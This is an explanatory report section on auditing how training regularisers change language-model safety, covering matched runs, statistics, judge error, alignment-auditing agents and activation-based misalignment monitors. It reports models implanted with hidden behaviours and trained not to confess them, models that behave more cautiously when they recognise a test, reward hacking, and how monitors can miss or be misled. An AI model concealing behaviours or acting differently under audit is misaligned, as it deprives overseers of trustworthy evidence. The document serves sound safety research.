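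Training a model to be consistent in one situation can also cause harm in another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to stop a Gemma model from producing distressed replies when users repeatedly rejected its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, but the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, even when it should have refused.

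## Auditing by comparing matched training runs

The most direct way to find out how a regulariser affects a model's behaviour is to train the model with and without it. Matched runs differ only in the regulariser under test, so if the same difference in behaviour appears across many of them, the regulariser probably caused it. Much of the causal evidence in the earlier sections comes from such comparisons, though several used only one or two runs per setting.

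### The procedure

1. Before training, write down the suspected effect, the test that would show it, and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Train models with the regulariser off, at its usual strength and at a higher strength, using several random seeds for each.
3. Train control models on harmless data at the same three strengths.
4. Save checkpoints throughout training.
5. Compare the models after equal numbers of steps and also at equal task performance.
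6. Test them on inputs where the candidate rules disagree.
7. Report each run and each subgroup separately, and look for rare failures.

Choosing the test in advance stops researchers from picking the questions that happen to show an effect. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study of emergent misalignment found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen beforehand. The smallest change that matters can be a simple threshold. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a method counts as changing the risk only if it moves the misalignment rate by more than a threshold, ε.

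The higher strength makes an effect easier to see, and a harm that grows steadily with strength is less likely to be due to chance. The audit still needs a comparison at the usual strength, because some effects appear only when a regulariser is strong.

Comparing models after equal training steps can lead to a different conclusion from comparing them at equal task performance. Suppose that after 100 steps the unregularised model scores 90% on its task and gives harmful answers 6% of the time, while the regularised one scores 70% and gives them 2% of the time. If the regularised model also reaches 6% harmful answers by the time it scores 90%, its lower rate at 100 steps only reflects slower training. If it never reaches 90%, that is also a finding. The checkpoints make it possible to compare the models at equal performance, but the task scores have to be precise. *A Sober Look at Progress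 in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a maths test with 30 questions, where one question moves the score by 3.3 points.

The control models are necessary because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless. If harmful answers rise from 1% to 12% after training on insecure code, and to 4% after training on secure code, only 8 of the 11 extra points come from the insecure content. Auditors should measure the regulariser's effect on those 8 points and on the other 3 separately. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used another control, a model fine-tuned on its own answers to the training questions. This did much less damage than fine-tuning on human-written answers to the same questions, so most of the harm came from the new content and not from fine-tuning itself.

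Inputs for which two possible rules give different answers serve the same purpose as the invalid bracket strings in the weight decay experiment. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests might have learned to recognise harm, or just to react to alarming words. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would distinguish between these rules, as would a harmful request in neutral language.

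Averages can also hide what individual runs learned. Li and colleagues found that their bracket models clustered around particular rules. If half the runs count brackets and half check the nesting, their average accuracy describes neither group. However, each extra subgroup comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent subgroups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

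### How many answers

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise in harmful answers from p₁ = 1% to p₂ = 3%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the power). The number of answers needed from each arm, meaning each version of the training, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

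The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the significance level and the power. The formula gives about 765 answers, and a slightly stricter version gives 768, so 770 is a sensible round number. If a stronger regulariser raised the rate to 6%, about 210 answers would be enough.

Detecting rare failures takes more answers. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 answers, an audit needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. If none of 770 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be about 0.4%.

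These figures assume independent answers, but repeated answers to the same question are correlated. Suppose an auditor collects 32 answers to each of 24 questions, 768 in total, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2. The auditor then learns roughly as much about how the model behaves on questions of that kind as from 107 independent answers. Asking both arms the same questions removes some of this noise from the comparison, but adding questions usually helps more than collecting more answers to each one.

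### How many runs

Sampling more answers from one trained model shows only what that model does. If a fault appears in 10% of training runs, the chance of missing it in n runs is 0.9ⁿ, so an auditor needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five runs give a 41% chance and two give 19%.

Seeing a fault also doesn't show that the regulariser caused it. By the earlier formula, showing that a regulariser raises the share of faulty runs from 10% to 40% takes about 30 runs with the regulariser and about 30 without.

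When the harm varies by degree between runs, spreading the same number of answers over more runs gives a more precise estimate of its average rate. Suppose the rate of harmful answers averages 3% but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 770 answers from one run, the standard error of the estimated average is about 2.1 points, nearly all of it due to differences between runs. Taking 77 answers from each of ten runs instead reduces it to about 0.9 points.

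### Underspecification in language models

Underspecification studies, such as D'Amour and colleagues' work on image classifiers, measure this variation between runs. They use stress tests, which are inputs designed to expose differences, to compare models that differ only in the random seed and score about equally on validation data.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in a similar way in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained with three seeds for each of 25 datasets, and gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds, which made 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful prompts, then correlated these rates between pairs of models.

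| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but not the same run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing only the pretraining seed therefore altered which prompts a model failed on almost as much as changing both the seed and the data. Data mattered more for the average failure rate, where it accounted for 49% of the variation, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed, though these estimates are imprecise. A developer who repeats only the safety training would miss more than half of the variation that comes from seeds.

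Reusing a seed doesn't make pretraining runs matched. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed and data order, and the two new models agreed with each other barely more than models with different seeds did. The repeats differed only through small random variations in GPU calculations. For long runs, an auditor therefore has to average over several runs in each arm to isolate the regulariser's effect, because comparing one pair with the same seed isn't enough.

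Fine-tuning seeds can matter too. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless dataset. After four passes through the data, the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. If only the highest- or lowest-scoring model had been trained with a regulariser, the nine-point gap between them would have looked like the regulariser's effect. Some of the gap probably came from randomness in the answers, which also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly.

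Models that score equally at one stage of training may behave differently after the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), six branches of one model differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical supervised fine-tuning, they scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then trained them all on the same preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better). The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points in a branch whose pretraining had ended with web text, and by 24 in one whose pretraining had ended with text about safety. Auditors who tested these models only after fine-tuning would have judged them equivalent, so matched runs should go through every later stage of training that the real model will.

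### Judge error

Auditors usually have another model judge the answers, because reading thousands of them takes people too long. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers but also flags 2% of harmless ones. If the true rates of harmful answers are 1% and 3%, it will flag about 2.8% and 4.3%. The difference is smaller and the measured rates vary more by chance, so detecting it takes about 2,200 answers per arm instead of 770.

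Collecting more answers can't correct a judge that makes different errors in the two arms, which might happen if a regulariser changes the length or tone of answers and the judge reacts to that. Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score 100 completions and found only moderate agreement between them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). One of the models gave identical scores 94% of the time when it repeated the task, but a judge can also repeat the same errors.

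The best check on the judge's labels is to have people label a sample from each arm without knowing which arm it came from. When Chang and colleagues did this for 1,200 answers, the difference between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The judge's labels gave the right direction but may have overstated the size of the difference.

### Automated behavioural audits

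The tests so far each check for an effect that somebody suspected, but automated audits can search more widely. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, for example, starts from short written instructions about what to investigate. It simulates conversations with the model under test, has judge models score them for problems such as deception, and passes the most worrying ones to people.

Researchers measure how much such audits miss by implanting a known behaviour in a model and checking whether an auditing agent can find it. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes three agents with different jobs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 target models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess it.

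| Audit | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, finding a hidden goal | 13% of single attempts; 42% when combining many |
| Anthropic, open-ended search | 7 of 10 implanted behaviours found |
| Anthropic, building a test for a named behaviour | 88% of attempts separated models with and without it |
| AuditBench, agent using ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench, agent with the best tool | 58.0% of attempts |
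| AuditBench, hardest type of target, average over tools | 22.2% of attempts |

The 88% figure is the most relevant to matched runs because the task is to tell two models apart. However, someone must name the behaviour first. The AuditBench agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and fairly small model, so current agents may find more.

Repeating an audit helps less than one would expect from the averages. If every attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would almost certainly succeed. But the chances vary greatly between behaviours. On one target that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent using ordinary chat succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts. At that rate, ten attempts would find the behaviour less than half the time. Switching tools can help more than repeating the audit, as several tools found this behaviour in at least 14 of 16 attempts.

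False alarms are harder to assess. An AuditBench attempt succeeds if any of ten guesses is right, so a successful agent can still make nine wrong guesses. Some guesses may also describe real quirks that the original model already had. A tool that steered models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the detection rate fell to 22.3% with that tool.

Implanted behaviours may also be weaker than intended, in which case failing to find one isn't really a miss. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only 7 of 13 AuditBench models clearly showed their stated behaviour when checked. These were smaller Qwen versions, though, while the detection rates above come from Llama models.

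Models can also recognise tests, and Anthropic warns that a model may behave more cautiously in an audit than in real use. This could distort even a matched comparison if the regulariser affects how easily a model recognises a test.

### Effects nobody thought to test

Another approach is to compare the two models' ordinary answers and describe whatever differs. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had one language model read pairs of answers and propose a difference. A second language model then used that description to guess which of the two compared models had written new answers. They kept only descriptions that passed a statistical test, set so that at most about 5% of those kept should be false.

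The method recovered a deliberately added personality in every trial. It also revealed a surprising side effect of changing ten facts, some about Albania, in a Llama model. The edited model drifted towards the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, while its scores on a standard yes-or-no personality test hardly changed. Results for a model trained to forget Harry Potter depended on the prompts. None of the 135 differences proposed for personality prompts passed testing, but about 10 of 50 did for prompts about people and other named things. Generating and testing each proposal cost about $0.09, or about $12 for 135.

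*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 real user prompts to compare a model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The paper's methods detected the harmful advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of the new comparisons. They missed a second model's learned assumption that its user was female, because that assumption never appeared in its answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues note that their framework can't count the differences it misses.

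Both methods establish that two particular models differ, but not that the regulariser caused the difference. Two models trained without it might differ just as much because of their seeds. An auditor should therefore also compare pairs of unregularised runs, and keep only differences that separate the regularised runs as a group from the unregularised ones. If a trait is stronger in all five regularised runs than in any of five unregularised ones, the probability of that ordering by chance is 1 in 252. With three runs in each group it is 1 in 20, which is weak evidence after searching through dozens of possible differences.

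### Transfer from small models to large ones

Testing three regulariser strengths with 29 seeds each takes 87 training runs. That many runs is feasible for fine-tuning a small model but not for pretraining a leading one, so most audits of pretraining have to use smaller models.

Some evidence suggests that results transfer to moderately larger models. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, this is evidence only about the methods' intended benefits. Anthropic checked a limited set of abilities, rejected methods that damaged them, and acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged others. A developer who pilots a regulariser on a 1-billion-parameter model before using it on a 671-billion-parameter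 one is also extrapolating much further.

Earlier sections gave examples of effects that changed with model size or depth. Training on insecure code consistently caused emergent misalignment only in open models above 200 billion parameters, so an audit of small models would have missed it. Weight decay favoured different bracket rules in two-layer and three-layer models, and consistency training reduced reward hacking in smaller models but increased it in larger ones.

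The variation between seeds may also change with model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models' predictions differed between seeds during training. After an early period of divergence, larger models became more similar again, but smaller ones never did. Predictions of rare words also converged less reliably than those of common words. A pilot on small models may therefore overstate how much large models vary, and it makes sense to look for the remaining variation in rare content.

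Testing several model sizes is better than testing one, because it shows whether an effect grows, shrinks or reverses as models get larger. A larger model might show an effect even if a small one doesn't.

### Interactions between hyperparameters

A regulariser's effect can depend on the learning rate, the length of training, the LoRA rank and other settings. To check for an interaction with the learning rate, an auditor can train models with and without the regulariser at both a low and a high rate. The interaction is the regulariser's effect at the high rate minus its effect at the low rate. Because this is a difference between two differences, its standard error is twice that of the effect averaged over both rates, so estimating it equally precisely takes four times as many runs.

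Full grids soon become too large. Testing three regulariser strengths, three learning rates and two model sizes with five seeds each requires 90 runs. Auditors therefore have to test only the interactions that matter most. For weight decay, the learning rate is an obvious choice because AdamW's decay depends on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient.

Auditors also have to decide whether to retune the other settings when the regulariser changes. Keeping them fixed isolates the effect of the regulariser, but may compare a well-tuned model with a badly tuned one. Retuning is closer to what developers do, but then the runs differ in more than the regulariser. Where the choice affects the result, auditors should report both results.

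### Cheaper designs

| Design | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Sampling more answers from one trained model | All variation between training runs |
| Repeating only the fine-tuning | Variation between pretraining runs |
| Branching several runs from one checkpoint | Effects of the regulariser before the branch, and variation between earlier runs |
| Auditing smaller models | Effects that appear only at larger sizes |
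| Comparing two existing models | Most of the evidence about what caused a difference |

Of these, resampling answers takes the least compute. In *SHARD* (2026), a study of a method for making models safer and more helpful, the researchers lacked the resources to retrain every model with several seeds, so they sampled five sets of answers from fixed models. They acknowledged that this doesn't replace retraining.

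Branching is often the best compromise. Lu and colleagues started all six branches from a checkpoint that had already trained on 49 billion tokens, so pretraining took 52 billion tokens in total, compared with the 297 billion that six separate runs would have needed. But branching can't reveal effects that depend on the start of training, such as those of a large initial learning rate on spurious features. It can also miss effects that build up slowly. When Lu and colleagues made the changed part of training only a few ten-thousandths as long as the training before it, the difference between branches almost disappeared.

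## Auditing from activations, gradients and weights

Comparing matched runs shows a regulariser's effect only on the inputs an auditor thinks to test. A model's internals might show the effect before anyone finds an input that triggers it. Researchers have tried to predict behaviour from attention patterns, activations, gradients and weights. Some of these signals work well in the setting where researchers calibrated them, but they often fail when the model or training method changes, and adding a regulariser can be such a change.

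### Predicting the bracket rule from attention

The bracket transformers are a good test case because they all label ordinary strings correctly but follow different rules on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on ordinary strings alone. They measured the attention from the end-of-string token to each earlier bracket. In some heads, this attention separates positions that violate the nesting rule, where closing brackets have so far outnumbered opening ones, from those that don't. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings containing both kinds of position.

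Of the two- and three-layer models with a hierarchical head, 96% went on to reject more than half of the invalid strings, as the nesting rule requires. Only 68% of the models that behaved this way had a detectable hierarchical head.

The researchers also made predictions for held-out models. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

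| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, knowing the training recipe was more useful than looking inside the model. Attention patterns helped when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, which is closer to an auditor's position with an untried regulariser. The method needs the model's weights, and it also needs similar models whose OOD behaviour is already known, so that the auditor can tell which attention patterns matter.

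### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

Some of the heads that predict nesting work against it. Li and colleagues identified them by ablation, forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with "violation-detecting" heads then followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected if those heads helped to apply it, while models with "sign-matching" heads followed it more closely.

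The string `())(()` illustrates a possible reason. Only its third bracket violates the nesting rule. A violation-detecting head attends to that bracket, but a sign-matching head attends to violations only if the string also ends in a violation. Every OOD test string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the sign-matching head attends to harmless positions instead of those that show the string is invalid. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

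Ablation on ordinary data would not have revealed this. It lowered validation accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and OOD strings were weakly correlated (0.24).

An auditor can therefore use a correlated feature to flag models, but shouldn't assume that removing the feature will remove the behaviour. The correlation may also be different in another population of models. Suppose 50 of 100 models follow nesting, and an auditor who flags models with sign-matching heads catches 34 of them along with one or two others. If a new regulariser also produced these heads in ten of the 50 models that don't follow nesting, the share of correct flags would fall from 96% to 77%. This could plausibly happen, since weight decay did make sign-matching heads more common.

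### Activation shifts during fine-tuning

In language models, auditors can measure how far fine-tuning moves the activations along a persona vector. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far its average activation had moved along each direction. They then used a statistical model to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers.

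They calibrated this monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, fine-tuned with LoRA. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The table compares the monitor with simpler signals.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
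| Evil persona vector alone | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Size of the LoRA update, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the LoRA update, total | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Much of the monitor's advantage depends on how it combines the seven numbers. With a simple linear model instead of a random forest (an average of many decision trees), it missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1% of safe ones. The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so they are not independent.

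A further experiment supports the claim that the monitor detects harmful content and not just fine-tuning. It compared matched models trained on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, safe training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

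The monitor raised the alarm before misalignment crossed the threshold in only four of the 24 dangerous runs. In 16 it did so at the same checkpoint, and in four it did so afterwards. Its main use is in deciding when to run a full behavioural test. It also transfers unevenly. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint before the researchers recalibrated it on that model's own runs, and 16.4% afterwards. It failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration didn't make it reliable. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which a direction transferred from Qwen to Gemma did well on a small set of prompts but poorly on the full set of 115.

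*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can behave very differently, and that particular behaviours can shift a lot even when the overall rate is low. A monitor calibrated to predict the overall rate could miss these shifts.

Zhang and colleagues, in their study of learning-rate schedules, used the original model's activations on each test question to predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Fitting the predictor requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so this method can extend a behavioural test but can't replace one.

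### Gradients as an early signal

The gradient's direction shows what training is pushing a model towards before its behaviour changes. Measuring it requires the weights and the training data, but the model doesn't need to generate any answers. Grant and colleagues used this direction to predict whether preventative steering with one trait's vector would protect against another trait.

Before training, adding the evil vector made the gradient push away from both evil and sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy vector made it push away from sycophancy but slightly towards evil. The results after training matched this pattern. At a strength of 5, the evil vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector reduced evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

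The same measurement would have been misleading in other cases. With no protection, the average gradient on the sycophancy data initially pointed very slightly away from sycophancy, yet training made the model highly sycophantic. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination strongly shifted the gradient but lowered the final hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

The result of a gradient audit also depends on when the gradient is measured. In ordinary training on evil data, the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which training pushed the model fell from 0.0122 at the start to −0.0041 at the end, because the model had already learned the trait. An auditor who measured only the final gradient could wrongly conclude that the data discouraged evil.

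### Weight updates and known directions

An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compare the change in weights with a direction already linked to misalignment, without running any prompts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Fierro and Roger showed in 2025 that the cosine similarity between the change and the direction can detect emergent misalignment during training. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest using this similarity to decide when to stop training, but note that the evidence is limited to 7-billion-parameter models.

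Cosine similarity measures an update's direction but not its size, so it can be hard to interpret when a regulariser changes. Suppose an update moves 3 units along the misalignment direction and 4 units at right angles to it, giving a cosine of 0.6. If a regulariser cuts the movement at right angles to 1 unit, the cosine rises to 0.95, although the update moves just as far towards misalignment. Reporting the movement along the misalignment direction as well as the cosine would avoid mistaking the higher cosine for more movement towards misalignment.

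Updates in real products may also be harder to interpret than those in deliberately misaligned models. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compared 319 weight matrices in a released medical model with their counterparts in the original model. The changes were spread across many layers and directions. The paper treats them only as a guide to where to experiment, because the size of a change doesn't show that it affects behaviour.

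### Signals that did not track misalignment

Rao and colleagues found that two signals from earlier work, a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights and a spike in the size of the gradient, did not reliably coincide with emergent misalignment. They measured the turn by comparing the weights at each step with those five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between these two differences is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, since the differences then point in opposite directions, and 1 if the weights reverse course.

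In their runs alternating between risky and safe financial advice, the LoRA weights changed direction sharply at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but this didn't match the change in misaligned answers. The sharp change did not recur in later phases, where the weights' direction fluctuated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient size also showed no clear spike when misalignment began.

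This is evidence against using these two signals as alarms, though it comes from one model and mainly one dataset. It conflicts less with the results of Nghiem and colleagues than it might seem, because a turn or spike shows that training has changed course but not in which direction, whereas the trait monitor measures movement along directions chosen for relevance to alignment. The size of the LoRA update, which also ignores direction, performed badly in their comparison too. Neither study supports relying on a model's internals for advance warning.

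### Model diffing

Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find out what training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested a simple version on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 pieces of web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into related words, and also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. The words and the model's answers often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it.

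An auditing agent based on GPT-5 used this evidence to guess what each model had been trained to do. With five prompts to the models, it identified the general aim for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. In three of the six organisms with emergent misalignment, the difference data alone revealed harmful training data or abnormal behaviour.

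These organisms were unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, because every training example shared a subject and the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Replacing the trace with the original model's activations raised the loss on the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, lowered it on ordinary text. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a regulariser's effect in a typical product.

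### Data attribution

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. One common tool, the influence function, estimates how the weights would change if a developer removed an example and retrained:

change in weights ≈ H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. An auditor can combine this change with the gradient on a test input to estimate the example's effect on that input. The method requires the weights, the training data and usually a test input that already shows the behaviour, so it is better at explaining a problem than at predicting one.

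Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) undermines the formula because removing an example changes both the gradient and the uphill step that SAM takes before computing it. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ren, Jia and colleagues, 2025) derives corrected versions, one of which adds up gradients from saved checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint method estimated the effect of removing data in about 5 seconds, compared with 3,517 seconds for retraining. The resulting accuracy was 94.97%, compared with 95.00% from retraining. The match was much worse on CIFAR-100, at 72.3% compared with 78.9%.

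The correction has a small measured benefit for finding harmful examples. Retraining on CIFAR-10 without the worst-ranked 10% of examples gave 84.2% accuracy using the corrected method's ranking and 83.2% using the ranking from either of two standard methods, a difference within the reported variation. All of these tests measured accuracy on familiar data, so they don't show whether attribution can trace OOD behaviour.

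### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, measures a solution's complexity by how many nearby weights fit almost as well. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains this using the volume of weights near a minimum that have a loss within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly in proportion to ε^c, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent c is the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity in the formula from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. Unlike sharpness, it doesn't change when the weights are smoothly rescaled.

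The two-feature problem shows why this coefficient alone can't identify the right rule. With a squared loss, the weights that fit within ε form a strip of width proportional to √ε around the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so the coefficient is ½ everywhere on the line. This includes both (1, 0), which uses only the reliable feature, and (0, 0.5), which uses only the spurious one. In deeper networks the coefficient can differ between solutions, but a lower value means only that a solution is simpler in this sense.

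*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory covers test data from the same source as the training data, and lists predicting out-of-distribution behaviour as an open problem. It adds that the coefficient isn't well defined at saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. Training can spend long periods near such points, so even tracking the coefficient through training is difficult.

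### When the regulariser changes the signal

Preventative steering shows that a regulariser can change an audit signal without a corresponding change in behaviour. Grant and colleagues measured each model's activations along the evil vector after it was trained on evil data, relative to the original model's.

| Training | Shift along the evil vector | Evil score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | +5.7 | 91.7 |
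| Inoculation prompting | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −7.0 | 33.3 |

The inoculated and steered models were about equally evil, but their activations had moved in opposite directions. An auditor using this vector would conclude that the steered model was less evil than the original. This is probably because training had compensated for the added vector. Similarly, an audit of the 20 features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised could have missed the misalignment that later returned, probably through other features.

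Mixing in other data can also hide a model's training. When Minder and colleagues added as much ordinary web text as fine-tuning data, their auditing agents could no longer reliably identify the training aim. Llama also learned its false beliefs less well, even with much less added text, but this effect was considerably smaller in Qwen and Gemma. In those two models, the added text removed much more of the evidence of training than of the trained belief. Developers who mix in safe data to prevent emergent misalignment may therefore also make any remaining harm harder to find.

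LoRA affects the trait monitor by changing how quickly activations shift during training. Activations drifted over about 60 steps with LoRA but shifted fully within 10 steps of full fine-tuning. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the LoRA-calibrated monitor unchanged to full fine-tuning, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints but still ranked checkpoints well.

An error like this could make a regulariser look safer than it is. Suppose an auditor compares two training methods that each produce 100 dangerous checkpoints, and the monitor misses 2% of them with the first method and 22% with the second. It will flag 98 and 78, so the second method will appear to produce about a fifth fewer dangerous checkpoints. Auditors should use behavioural tests to measure the monitor's error rates separately for each method before they treat a change in the signal as a change in the model's behaviour.
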